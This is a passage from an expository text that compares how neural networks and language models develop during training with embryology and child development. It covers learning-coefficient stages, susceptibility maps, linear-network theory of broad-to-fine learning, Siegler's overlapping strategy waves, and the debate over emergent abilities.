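The circuit began to form in LM2, when some of its heads started passing information to one another, thousands of steps before the change appeared in their attention patterns or the network's predictions. LM3 is also odd because the LLC fell while the loss improved slightly, which suggests that the network became simpler. Hoogland and colleagues know of no theory of network development that explains such stages.

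They also trained a smaller network to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. Plain measurements did worse on this network. The loss clearly showed two of the four boundaries, and standard measures of the landscape's curvature showed only one. But the boundaries found with the LLC depend on choices such as the spacing of checkpoints and how much to smooth the curve.

In the first version of the study, Hoogland and colleagues also looked for boundaries by finding sharp turns and circling in the three-dimensional curves of the networks' outputs. They drew each curve from three sides and called a moment a "form" if all three drawings showed one of these features. The language model had forms at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4, but none at the other two boundaries. The match was looser in the smaller network, where the form for the boundary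 at step 1,000 was at step 2,500.

The first version counted the forms as evidence for a landscape "in the sense of Waddington". The 2025 journal version drops the forms and the opening comparison with a cell, and claims only preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development. It reports five language-model runs instead of one, and the first four stages appear in all five. The measurements show that changes in degeneracy and changes in structure happen at about the same time. Although the title uses the word "drives", the text leaves it to future work to establish whether the changes in degeneracy cause the changes in structure.

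### Passages of text as cells

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied the same network and training run. In their analogy, a cell is a passage of text together with the token that follows it. They took 20,000 of these from each of 13 collections of text, 260,000 in all. Just as biologists describe a cell by how active each of its genes is, Wang and colleagues described each passage by 16 numbers, called susceptibilities, one for each attention head.

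A susceptibility measures what happens to one prediction when a head's weights change slightly:

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

Cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first quantity is how much a change to this one head damages the whole network. If changes that harm the network harm this prediction even more, χ is negative, and Wang and colleagues say the head "expresses" the token. If χ is positive, they say the head "suppresses" it.

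The word "suppresses" may be too strong. Because the formula subtracts the overall loss, each head's susceptibilities average to zero over the training text, so some must be positive whatever the head does. A positive value could just mean that the head matters less than usual for that token.

To see all the passages at once, Wang and colleagues used UMAP, a program that biologists also use to display gene activity. It draws points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. The result was a long, thin shape that they named the "rainbow serpent", after the colours they gave to different kinds of token. They described it in anatomical terms:

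- The axis from tail to head orders tokens by their average susceptibility over all 16 heads. Tokens that most heads express are at the tail, and those that most heads suppress are at the head.
- The axis from belly to back separates tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, which lie on the belly, from the ends of words, which lie along the back.

The serpent is thin because the attention heads mostly respond alike. The tail-to-head axis accounts for 98.81 percent of the variation at step 900 and 95.19 percent at the end of training. The belly-to-back axis accounts for only 2.6 percent at the end, so most of the structure that distinguishes one kind of token from another is in the small share of variation outside the tail-to-head axis.

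That remainder does contain real structure. Belly and back were not separated at step 9,000, but the separation was obvious by step 17,500, the end of LM4. Among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern, the share of variation along this axis rose from 2.3 to 6.4 percent. The heads that contribute most to the axis include the ones that form the induction circuit. Researchers already knew about this circuit, so it served as a test of the method, and the method passed. The result does not independently confirm the stages, because both studies measured the same training run by perturbing its weights at random.

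The serpent also has an unexpected "spacing fin" that sticks out from its lower back. The fin is made up of tokens for spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces increases towards its edge, reaching hundreds. Wang and colleagues infer that the network has some way of counting spaces, probably spread over many heads, but they have not found out how it works. The fin may be prominent because their method of dividing text into tokens leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

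UMAP can distort distances between groups that are far apart, make sparse and dense regions look about equally full, and, with some settings, draw clusters that do not exist. Wang and colleagues therefore varied the number of neighbours it uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and disregarded anything that did not appear in every version. The fin appeared in all of them, although it cannot be seen in a plot of the three main axes of variation. The average susceptibilities also change as the number of preceding spaces grows, which is evidence for the fin that does not depend on UMAP. The fin's history is harder to trust, because a program that distorts large distances is a poor guide to whether two groups touch. In the pictures, the fin separates from the body by step 9,000 and later rejoins it, first near the tail and then nearer the head.

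Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more runs with different seeds. All three ended with a similar body and a fin, even though different heads did the same jobs. The early separation of the spacing tokens occurred in only one of the three.

### Which of these is most like a cell?

| | Boukacem and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What plays the cell | One of 100 memories | The whole network | One of 260,000 passages of text |
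| What describes its state | 784 pixel values and ten labels | All the weights | 16 susceptibilities |
| What develops | Memories turn into different digits | The network gains structures and abilities | The network's responses to passages diverge |
| Main difference from a cell | A memory never divides | It has no neighbours | The passage itself never changes |

Only the memories differentiate in the ordinary sense, in which parts of one system start out alike and become different. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* follows a single network through stages, which is closer to following a whole embryo, and it has no population of parts that take different fates. The supposed cells in the serpent are passages of text rather than parts of the network, and the passages stay the same throughout training while the way the network processes them changes. The serpent's body is therefore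 a map of how the network sorts text, and a fin need not correspond to any particular component. Wang and colleagues accept this, and note that no small set of heads obviously accounts for the fin.

Of the three studies, the one by Boukacem and colleagues gained the most from the embryological framing. Waddington's picture led them to look for two-way splits and for intermediate states with several possible fates, and they found both. The framing contributed very little to the LLC, which comes from statistics, and Hoogland and colleagues removed most of the biology from their paper without changing the stages.

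Geneticists expose cells to many conditions and group genes whose activity rises and falls in step, assuming that such genes work together. Wang and colleagues applied this method to attention heads, using passages of text as the conditions. Looking at the whole population of passages also led them to the fin, which a test designed for a known circuit would have missed. But the fin is present in the finished network, so a researcher could have found it without watching it grow. Terms such as "dorsal" and "anterior" only label directions in the picture.

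Later work with susceptibilities uses a metaphor from physics. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) maps 780,000 susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, and calls the result a spectrum. It describes clusters for hundreds of patterns in ordinary language, mathematics and code, and reports that the structure persists across models of different sizes. This partly addresses the main limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledged, that they had studied a single very small kind of network, although 14 million weights is still tiny for a language model.

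## Why do networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

In 1828 the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer proposed that an embryo develops the general features of a large group of animals before the special features of the smaller groups within it. A vertebrate embryo, for example, has the beginnings of a spinal cord before it has feathers or fur. The rule works best from the middle of development onwards, because vertebrate embryos look most alike at that point and differ more before it.

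Research by psychologists including Frank Keil and Jean Mandler suggests that young children also learn broad distinctions first, separating animals from objects before they separate one kind of animal from another. In 2004 Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a neural network that learned to predict the properties of animals and plants. Its internal activity first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order, which they call progressive differentiation, from the equations of a simpler network.

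### Splitting the data into modes

Their simpler network is a deep linear network. It multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by another, with nothing nonlinear in between:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output ŷ is a list of predicted properties. A single matrix equal to W₂W₁ would compute the same thing, so the extra layer doesn't expand what the network can represent, but it does change how the network learns.

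A small data set has four items and seven properties, one of which (here called "grows") all the items share:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits such a table into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties, and has a strength, *s*. One mode treats all four items alike. Another separates the canary and salmon from the oak and rose, and links that contrast to moving versus having roots. Of the remaining two, one separates the canary from the salmon and the other separates the oak from the rose.

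The strengths depend on how many properties the items share. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For the animal–plant mode, we add the counts for the animals and subtract those for the plants, which gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. For the canary–salmon mode we get 3 − 2 = 1, and for the mode that treats all items alike, 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The strengths are proportional to the square roots of these totals, so the animal–plant mode is about 1.7 times as strong as the canary–salmon mode. A broad distinction is stronger because more items and more shared properties contribute to it.

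Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in their *Supplementary Information*, prove the same for larger hierarchies. They generate data from a tree in which each property starts at the root with one of two values and has a small chance of switching along each branch, so items with a more recent common ancestor are more alike. In such data, *s* always falls with each finer level of the tree.

### How the network learns one mode

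Let *c* be the strength with which the first layer transmits a mode and *d* the strength with which the second does. Their product, *a* = *cd*, is how much of the mode the network has learned, and training brings it towards *s*. On average, gradient descent changes the two layers as follows:

τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*)

τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*)

The term *s* − *cd* is the remaining error. Each layer's correction is this error multiplied by the strength of the other layer, so when both are weak, both learn slowly. If they start out small and equal, the two equations combine into one:

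τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

Its solution is

*a*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *t* is time in passes through the data, *a*₀ is the initial value of *a*, and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The constant τ sets the time scale, and a smaller learning rate makes τ larger.

A mode reaches half its final strength at *t* = (τ/2*s*) ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1). If *a*₀ = 0.001, a mode with *s* = 3 reaches this point at about 1.33τ and a mode with *s* = 1 at about 3.45τ. When the strong mode is half learned, the weak one has reached 1.4 percent of its final strength.

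| Time | Strong mode (*s* = 3), share learned | Weak mode (*s* = 1), share learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3τ | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 4τ | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 5τ | over 99.9% | 96% |

The weak mode barely seems to change for a long time and then rises quickly, although it follows one smooth equation throughout. While *a* is small, it doubles at regular intervals, about every 0.35τ for the weak mode and every 0.12τ for the strong one. Going from 0.001 to 0.002 makes no visible difference to the predictions, but after nine doublings the weak mode is about half learned. Growth then slows because little error remains. Starting from smaller weights delays the rise without slowing it. If *a*₀ is a thousand times smaller, the weak mode reaches half strength 3.45τ later but still takes 2.2τ to go from 10 to 90 percent.

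A network with a single layer has no such plateau. Starting from zero, all its modes reach half strength at 0.69τ, whatever their *s*. The broad-to-fine order therefore depends on both the data and the network having more than one layer. Adding more layers slows learning somewhat but keeps the pattern.

The loss plateaus when training passes slowly near a saddle. The loss from a single mode is proportional to (*cd* − *s*)², which has a saddle where *c* and *d* are both 0, as in the earlier example with two weights. Once the network has learned its strongest mode, it is near another saddle. The slopes for the learned mode are close to 0 there because its error has gone, and the slopes for the next mode are close to 0 because its weights are still tiny. The memories that Boukacem and colleagues trained on digits also stayed near saddles for a while before they split.

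### Mistakes along the way

The theory also predicts that some errors grow before they shrink. When training is complete, the network's prediction of whether a salmon flies is the sum of ¼ from the mode common to all items, ¼ from the animal–plant mode, and −½ from the canary–salmon mode, which gives the correct answer, 0. But the canary–salmon mode develops last, so the prediction first rises towards ½ and then falls back. For a while, the network predicts that animals in general tend to fly. In a single-layer network, by contrast, every prediction moves steadily towards its correct value.

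Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones, which experience could not have taught them. They also consider how a network generalises a new fact, such as a pine having some unfamiliar property. Early in training, the network extends the property to many other items, and later only to similar ones. Children likewise generalise more narrowly as they get older. One equation accounts for several findings, which supports the theory, but the matches are qualitative and do not show that the equation fits the timing of any child's learning.

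### When the order changes

The network learns strong distinctions before weak ones, and broad distinctions are not always the strongest. If categories at a middle level differ sharply from one another, so that their properties tend to be opposite, that level can have the largest *s*. Saxe and colleagues suggest this as one reason people learn names such as "bird" more quickly than "animal" or "robin". This need not contradict the findings about young children, because naming experiments usually involve older participants. How often people hear each name may also matter, but in experiments that control for frequency, people still often learn middle-level categories first.

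The equation assumes that no two inputs resemble each other, whereas a child sees that a canary looks more like a robin than like an oak. Such resemblances can speed up or slow down learning. For example, Saxe and colleagues trained a network to compute how much longer one side of a rectangle was than the other. The more closely the two lengths varied together, the longer training took, because the difference between them varied less. The equation also assumes that the network has learned almost nothing before training starts. If it has already learned a good deal, learning can follow a very different course.

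Rogers and McClelland saw broad distinctions form in their network's internal activity, but such activity does not always reflect what a network has learned. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that a two-layer linear network can predict a hierarchy perfectly while representing the items internally in almost any arrangement, including one shaped like an elephant. The internal similarities must reflect the hierarchy in certain solutions that minimize either the size of the weights or the combined size of the internal activity and output weights. Training from small initial weights brings a network close to such a solution. A researcher who finds no broad-to-fine order in a network's internal activity therefore can't conclude that its predictions lack one.

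### Beyond linear networks

Practical networks are nonlinear, and many of them also learn in bursts separated by plateaus. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trace this to the fact that, in many kinds of network, two units with identical weights stay identical during training and so act as one. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrower one, and the narrower network's best solution is often a saddle for the wide network. Training that starts near such a state approaches the best solution available to one unit, slows down, brings another unit into use, and repeats the process. The units can be neurons, the pattern detectors of an image network, or attention heads.

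But the source of the stages differs between architectures. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on data whose modes were all equally strong. In a linear network, every plateau except the initial one disappeared, as the equation for *a* implies. In a simplified attention network, the plateaus became shorter but remained, because they came from chance differences in the initial weights. Growth in the attention network resembles d*v*/d*t* = *v*², in which larger values also grow by a larger percentage. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Stages in an attention network are therefore not enough to show that the data contain a hierarchy.

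Some networks don't learn this way. Networks with large random initial weights usually learn smoothly instead of in stages. Networks whose units use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, start out like linear networks but probably don't go on to visit a series of saddles. Zhang and colleagues analysed learning only in two-layer networks, although some deeper ones behaved similarly in simulations. They leave open which layers of a full transformer would bring new units into use.

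Deeper nonlinear networks show some of the same preference for simple structure. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) studied ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs. They proved that in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the strongest mode of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other, which makes it at least twice as large in the sixteenth layer.

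A deep network may nevertheless leave its first saddle without separating one feature from another. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) analysed single-output networks learning a combination of several features. All the features' contributions grew together, in proportions that the data and the target fixed in advance. This is consistent with the linear theory, because the table of correlations between inputs and outputs has only one row when there is one output, and so only one mode. The broad-to-fine order in Saxe and colleagues' model thus also depends on the network having several properties to predict. Rawal and DeWeese's result covers only the first escape, so features could still separate later.

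They also worked out how long the first plateau lasts, which depends on how many layers start with small weights. Making those weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau only modestly if there are two such layers, but about a hundredfold if there are four. Their predictions agreed closely with simulations on two standard image collections.

Plateaus can also occur on tasks where the linear theory predicts no learning. One example is parity, the task of reporting whether an odd number of a few chosen inputs are switched on. With random inputs, no single input is correlated with the answer, so *s* is 0 and a linear network never learns the task. Nonlinear networks can, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which they did so abruptly, after gradual progress that did not appear in the loss. It also reports a finding that transformers are so strongly biased toward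 simple functions that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data.

Researchers often summarise such results by saying that networks learn simple things first, but they define "simple" differently. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that several definitions in use are not equivalent. Zhang and colleagues call a solution simple if it needs few units. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues call a solution simple if it has a short description, and a network moves to a more complex one when its predictions improve enough to justify the longer description. This happens as the amount of training data grows, which is different from training for longer on the same data. Neither definition guarantees that the simple solution is a broad category such as "animal".

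### Similar orders with different causes

The order in which Saxe and colleagues' network learns distinctions comes from the statistics of its data, so changing which properties occur together can change that order. In an embryo, the order of development comes from gene regulation, in which early genes and signals between cells, such as those that mark out a fruit fly's segments, set up the conditions for later ones. An embryo has no set of examples to learn from, so nothing in it corresponds to *s*.

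"General" also has two meanings here. Von Baer compared embryos of different species, whereas a network learns broad distinctions between items in its own training data. A chick embryo develops the features of a vertebrate before those of a bird, but it does not distinguish birds from fish. The timing also differs, because the linear network's internal representations of different items are most alike at the start of training, while vertebrate embryos become most alike partway through development.

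Evolution indirectly connects embryonic development and network learning. Living things share properties in nested groups because they descend from common ancestors, and Saxe and colleagues designed their branching data to imitate that process. Common descent helps explain both why vertebrate embryos share early features and why data about animals form a hierarchy. But it affects embryos through inherited genes and networks through correlations among their training examples.

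A shared cause is more plausible for networks and children, since children do learn from experience. But a child with some built-in knowledge of animals might also separate them from objects early. Experiments with invented categories could help tell these explanations apart by making a fine distinction statistically stronger than a broad one and testing which one children learn first.

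## Do minds and networks develop in stages or in overlapping waves?

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages. While working in Paris in 1919, he noticed that children of different ages made different kinds of mistakes on the same problems. He came to believe that younger children reason differently from older ones, rather than just knowing less. In his theory, children up to about age two learn through their senses and movements. From two to about seven, they use words and mental images, but appearances easily mislead them. From seven to about eleven, they reason logically about things they can see and handle, and after that they can also reason about abstract possibilities.

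Piaget's best-known evidence is the conservation task. An experimenter fills two identical glasses with water to the same level, and the child agrees that they hold the same amount. The experimenter then pours the water from one into a taller, narrower glass and asks again. Most five-year-olds say that the taller glass now has more. Most children over seven say that the amounts are still equal, because nobody added or removed any water.

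### What counts as a stage

A strong claim that children develop in stages has four parts:

- Every child goes through the stages in the same order.
- The change is qualitative. A five-year-old who compares heights and a seven-year-old who thinks about the pouring are using different methods, and the older child is not just applying the same method more accurately.
- Performance on many tasks changes together, because a stage is supposed to be a feature of the child's thinking in general.
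- The change is abrupt, with a short transition between long stable periods.

Any of these can be true without the others. Children learn to count to ten before a hundred, for example, but nobody regards counting to a hundred as a stage.

The claim that performance on many tasks changes together has had the most problems. Children usually understand first that spreading out a row of counters doesn't change how many there are, much later that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change its weight, and later still that it doesn't change its volume. Piaget knew about this unevenness and called it horizontal décalage (French for "gap" or "lag"). But if children apply the same logic to different properties years apart, a child's stage is a poor guide to what the child can do.

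Children also succeed earlier than Piaget expected when the task is easier. James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson had a "naughty teddy bear" disturb the row of counters, apparently by accident, and many more children aged four to six then answered correctly. One explanation is that children assume an adult wants a new answer when the adult deliberately changes something and repeats the question. Piaget also thought that infants don't fully grasp that hidden objects still exist until about the age of two. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues found that five-month-olds looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a box hidden behind it, as if this surprised them. A child may pass an easier test without the understanding that the harder one requires, so neither experiment settles when that understanding develops. Psychologists still disagree about when infants grasp that hidden objects persist.

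### Several strategies at once

Psychologists used to think that six- and seven-year-olds added small numbers only by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". This is called the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller number. It predicts that solution times rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and many studies found that they did.

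Robert Siegler (1988), in *Transitions in Strategy Choices*, explains why this conclusion was wrong. He measured solution times again, but also asked the children how they solved each problem. The average times still rose in a straight line, but the children reported five strategies. Most children used at least three, and the min strategy was used on only 36 percent of trials. On those trials, the min strategy's prediction accounted for 86 percent of the variation in solution times. On the others, it always accounted for less than 40 percent, which suggests that the children's reports were largely accurate.

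An average can mislead in this way. Suppose a child adding two numbers counts up from the larger on one trial in three, taking a second per count, and on the other two remembers the answer in one second. The average time still rises in a straight line, by a third of a second for each increase of one in the smaller number, although the child usually doesn't count.

Siegler concluded that children of any age have several strategies and, as they grow, change how often they use each one. Plotted against age, these frequencies rise and fall like overlapping waves. According to Science News' *Learning in Waves*, he attributes the apparent staircase of stages to experiments that remove variation to find the typical strategy for each age. *Microgenetic patterns of children's multiplication learning* (2012) reports that a statistical model of how multiplication strategies come and go also supports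 overlapping waves.

To watch a new strategy appear, Siegler and Eric Jenkins used the microgenetic method, in which researchers observe the same children very frequently while their behaviour is changing. They gave four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy seven addition problems a day for about 30 sessions. After each problem they asked how the child had solved it and checked the explanation against a video recording. Siegler reported in 1988, while the study was still under way, that seven of the nine children had discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some knew they had found a better method, while others said they had counted from one when the recording showed that they had started from the larger number.

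The researchers could identify the exact trial on which a child first used the min strategy, but the child kept using older strategies too. Harder problems sped up the shift to the min strategy. Counting from one is very slow for 24 + 3, whereas counting up from 24 takes three steps. Within two sessions of being given such problems, children used the min strategy on 65 percent of the trials that involved counting, up from 15 percent, and the gain lasted when the problems became easier again. A wave can therefore rise steeply if the child's experience changes.

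Siegler also built a computer simulation that reproduced much of this behaviour. It chooses strategies at random, with probabilities given by

probability of a strategy = its strength / total strength of all strategies

A strategy's strength depends on how fast and accurate it has been, both in general and on the problem at hand. New strategies get a temporary bonus, since otherwise the program would hardly ever try them. Whenever the program gives an answer, it associates that answer with the problem. Accurate counting therefore builds up a memory of the right answer, and in time the program can recall the answer instead of counting.

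Siegler found similar mixtures of strategies in spelling, telling the time and identifying words. These mixtures are strong evidence against the idea that a child has one method at each age, but weaker evidence against Piaget's broader stages, because a child could have several ways of adding and still be unable to reason about conservation.

### Do language models learn grammar in the same order as children?

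In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) asked whether language models learn grammar in a fixed order, whether they finish one skill before starting the next, and whether children learn in the same order. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on English Wikipedia articles, each with a different seed. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 kinds of sentence pair. A model passed an item if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, so guessing would score 50 percent.

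All 48 models ended above chance on 64 of the 96 tests. For each model, Evanson and colleagues ranked these 64 tests by how many training steps the model took to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical orders. The order was fairly reliable, at least for one architecture and one set of texts.

The models began learning some skills before they had finished learning others. Evanson and colleagues divided the tests into early, middle and late groups, and 95 percent of the tests in each group began to improve within the first 300 steps. The linear networks in Saxe and colleagues' theory behave similarly, since their weak modes also grow from the beginning, but more slowly. But early improvement does not always reflect progress in grammar. Evanson and colleagues' models favoured plural verbs at first, so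 their accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one.

The comparison with children used data that Naama Friedmann and colleagues collected from 54 Hebrew-speaking children between 18 months and almost six years old. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", and later relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". In 46 of the 48 models, accuracy on the corresponding English tests passed 55 percent in the same order. If the order were random, about eight models would have matched. But the models shared their data and design, so they are not 48 independent confirmations that models learn like children.

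The match also depends on the definition of "learned". A skill counts as acquired once a model reaches 90 percent of its final score on the test. By this measure, subject-verb agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models acquired. A model that eventually scores 95 percent must reach 85.5 percent, while one that eventually scores 55 percent needs only 49.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can make poorly learned skills appear to be learned early.

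The models did not really learn the last skill in the sequence either. In many test sentences, a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun. On relative clauses where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, the models never did better than chance. A larger GPT-2 trained on far more text scored above 75 percent, so the failure may be due to a lack of data.

The children's data raise a similar problem, since Friedmann and colleagues counted a structure as learned only if it appeared in a sample of the child's speech. The samples averaged 151 utterances. If a child uses a structure once in 300 utterances, a sample of that length has a 60 percent chance of not containing it. Rare structures would appear to develop late even if children mastered them early. Frequency might also explain the order in which the models learned structures, since they had more chances to learn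 common ones. Evanson and colleagues could not separate this explanation from the possibility that some structures are inherently harder.

### Competing strategies in networks

Networks can also have more than one strategy for solving a problem, and researchers can follow how the balance between strategies changes. "Strategy" here means only a method of computing the answer, since a network doesn't deliberately choose one.

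Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on sequences drawn from ten symbols. They generated each sequence using one of a fixed collection of probability sets, each of which gave the chances of one symbol following another. A network can predict the next symbol in two ways. It can identify which probability set from training generated the sequence (retrieval), or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence alone (inference). Both methods can use either how often each symbol occurs or how often each pair occurs in succession, which makes four strategies.

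For example, inference from pairs predicts that symbol B will follow symbol A with probability

(1 + number of times B has followed A) / (10 + number of times A has occurred)

If A has occurred 20 times and B followed it 14 times, the prediction is 15/30, or 50 percent.

At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues fitted a mixture of the four strategies to the network's predictions, and the fit was almost perfect. With 64 sets of probabilities in the training data, the network first relied mainly on inference from single symbols and then on inference from pairs. After about 1,000 steps, retrieval from pairs slowly took over. In another run, with 128 sets and a different way of representing positions, the network used retrieval from single symbols long before either pair-based strategy appeared. The loss on familiar kinds of sequence fell smoothly throughout that run, even when the network changed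 strategies.

In the run with 64 sets, the network improved on unfamiliar sequences when inference from pairs took over and became worse as retrieval replaced it. Park and colleagues predicted this rise and fall from mixtures of the four strategies fitted only to familiar sequences, which is good evidence that the strategies describe something real about the network. They also found traces of the memorised probabilities inside the network when it was using retrieval. The network appears to blend strategies within a single prediction, whereas a child uses one strategy on one problem and another on the next. The order of the strategies changed with the variety of the training data and with how the network represented positions.

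In Siegler's simulation, one strategy helps its replacement develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reports a related but more surprising interaction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer to label 12,800 kinds of handwritten characters. Each example showed two characters with their labels, then a third to label, which was always of the same kind as one of the first two. The network could find the matching character and copy its label, which is in-context learning, or it could memorise the label for each kind of character and pick that label from the two shown.

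Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels to find out which strategy determined the network's answer. After the swap, a network that copies gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Copying dominated early in training and memory dominated at the end, but the two coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

Both strategies used nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first layer. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training, their behavior barely changed, except in the very earliest ones. New networks trained on data where only copying worked got stuck for a long time, but they learned quickly if they were given a second layer from a network that had settled on the memory strategy. Parts of the slower strategy therefore help the faster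 one appear, even though the slower one later replaces it.

Remembering does not always replace copying. When one of the displayed characters was exactly the same image as the character to be labelled, copying became easier and remained the dominant strategy. The same change to the data preserved copying in a 12-layer transformer. These networks show the qualitative change that Piaget's theory requires, because copying a label and remembering one are different computations. But the strategies overlap, and the data determine which one the network ends up with.

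### Scoring rules and sudden change

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On some tests, models scored no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. The paper compares separate models of different sizes, not one model at different points in training, but the same measurement problem affects both kinds of comparison.

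Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model adds numbers whose sum has five digits, and it earns a point only if every digit is right. If each digit independently has a 50 percent chance of being right, the whole answer is right 3 percent of the time. This rises to 17 percent at 70 percent per digit, and to 59 percent at 90 percent. The score therefore stays low and then rises sharply, even though the model improves steadily on each digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues used smoother measures, most of the jumps became gradual improvements. The conservation task has a similar weakness, since it records only whether the child's answer is right, not how close the child came to changing it.

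However, a smoother measure isn't automatically better. Someone who needs the correct total can't use a sum with only four of its five digits right, so for that person the sudden improvement is real. The argument shows that a sudden rise in the score is not by itself evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied with evidence from more than 30 language models they had trained. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems, the models performed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of their size. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues rescored the exams with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct answer. After the threshold, performance climbed gradually, so they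 had found a delayed start rather than a jump.

A stronger reply comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of small networks that differed only in their random seeds. On addition problems longer than those in training, the networks fell into two groups, one much better than the other. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted symbol in each answer, so a scoring threshold alone cannot explain the gap.

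Researchers still disagree about how many reported jumps are genuine, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. Some now look for abrupt changes inside the network. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes this approach and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves allowed that some discontinuities could be genuine.

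### Five skills on one graph

The same learning can look gradual, stepwise or sudden depending on what a researcher plots. Suppose a network learns five skills, each along the S-shaped curve

skill level = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*t* − *m*)/3))

Here *t* is time in thousands of steps and *m* is the time at which the skill is half learned. The five values of *m* are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The third skill, for example, is half learned at 30,000 steps and takes about 13,000 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent.

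| Time (thousands of steps) | Third skill | Average of all five | Skills above 90% | Chance of success if a task needs all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 30% | 1 | 0% |
| 25 | 16% | 40% | 1 | 0% |
| 30 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0% |
| 35 | 84% | 60% | 2 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 97% | 70% | 3 | 2% |
| 45 | 99% | 80% | 3 | 13% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 89% | 4 | 48% |
| 55 | over 99.9% | 97% | 4 | 84% |
| 60 | over 99.9% | 99% | 5 | 96% |

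For most of this period, the average rises in almost a straight line. The number of skills above 90 percent forms a staircase, with one step every 10,000 steps of training. Success on a task that needs all five skills stays near zero for most of training and then rises quickly. (The last column treats each skill level as a probability and multiplies the five together.)

The average could also rise in steps. If each skill developed three times as fast but the midpoints stayed the same, the average would pause between one skill and the next. If all five midpoints came at nearly the same time, it would rise once and steeply, as Piaget's theory predicts when a child enters a new stage. The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found with the LLC also come from a single number that describes the whole network, so each stage could hide smaller changes.

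None of the curves in the example contains a true discontinuity. Steepness alone can't establish one, so psychologists studying how children solve balance-scale problems have also looked for other signs.

### Jumps hidden in a smooth loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, suspected that a language model's smooth loss curve conceals many separate episodes of learning. Averaging over examples hides some. Others are hard to find even in the loss on a single example, because it may require several skills. To add 347 and 285, for instance, a network must add the 4 and the 8 in the tens column and carry the 1 from the units.

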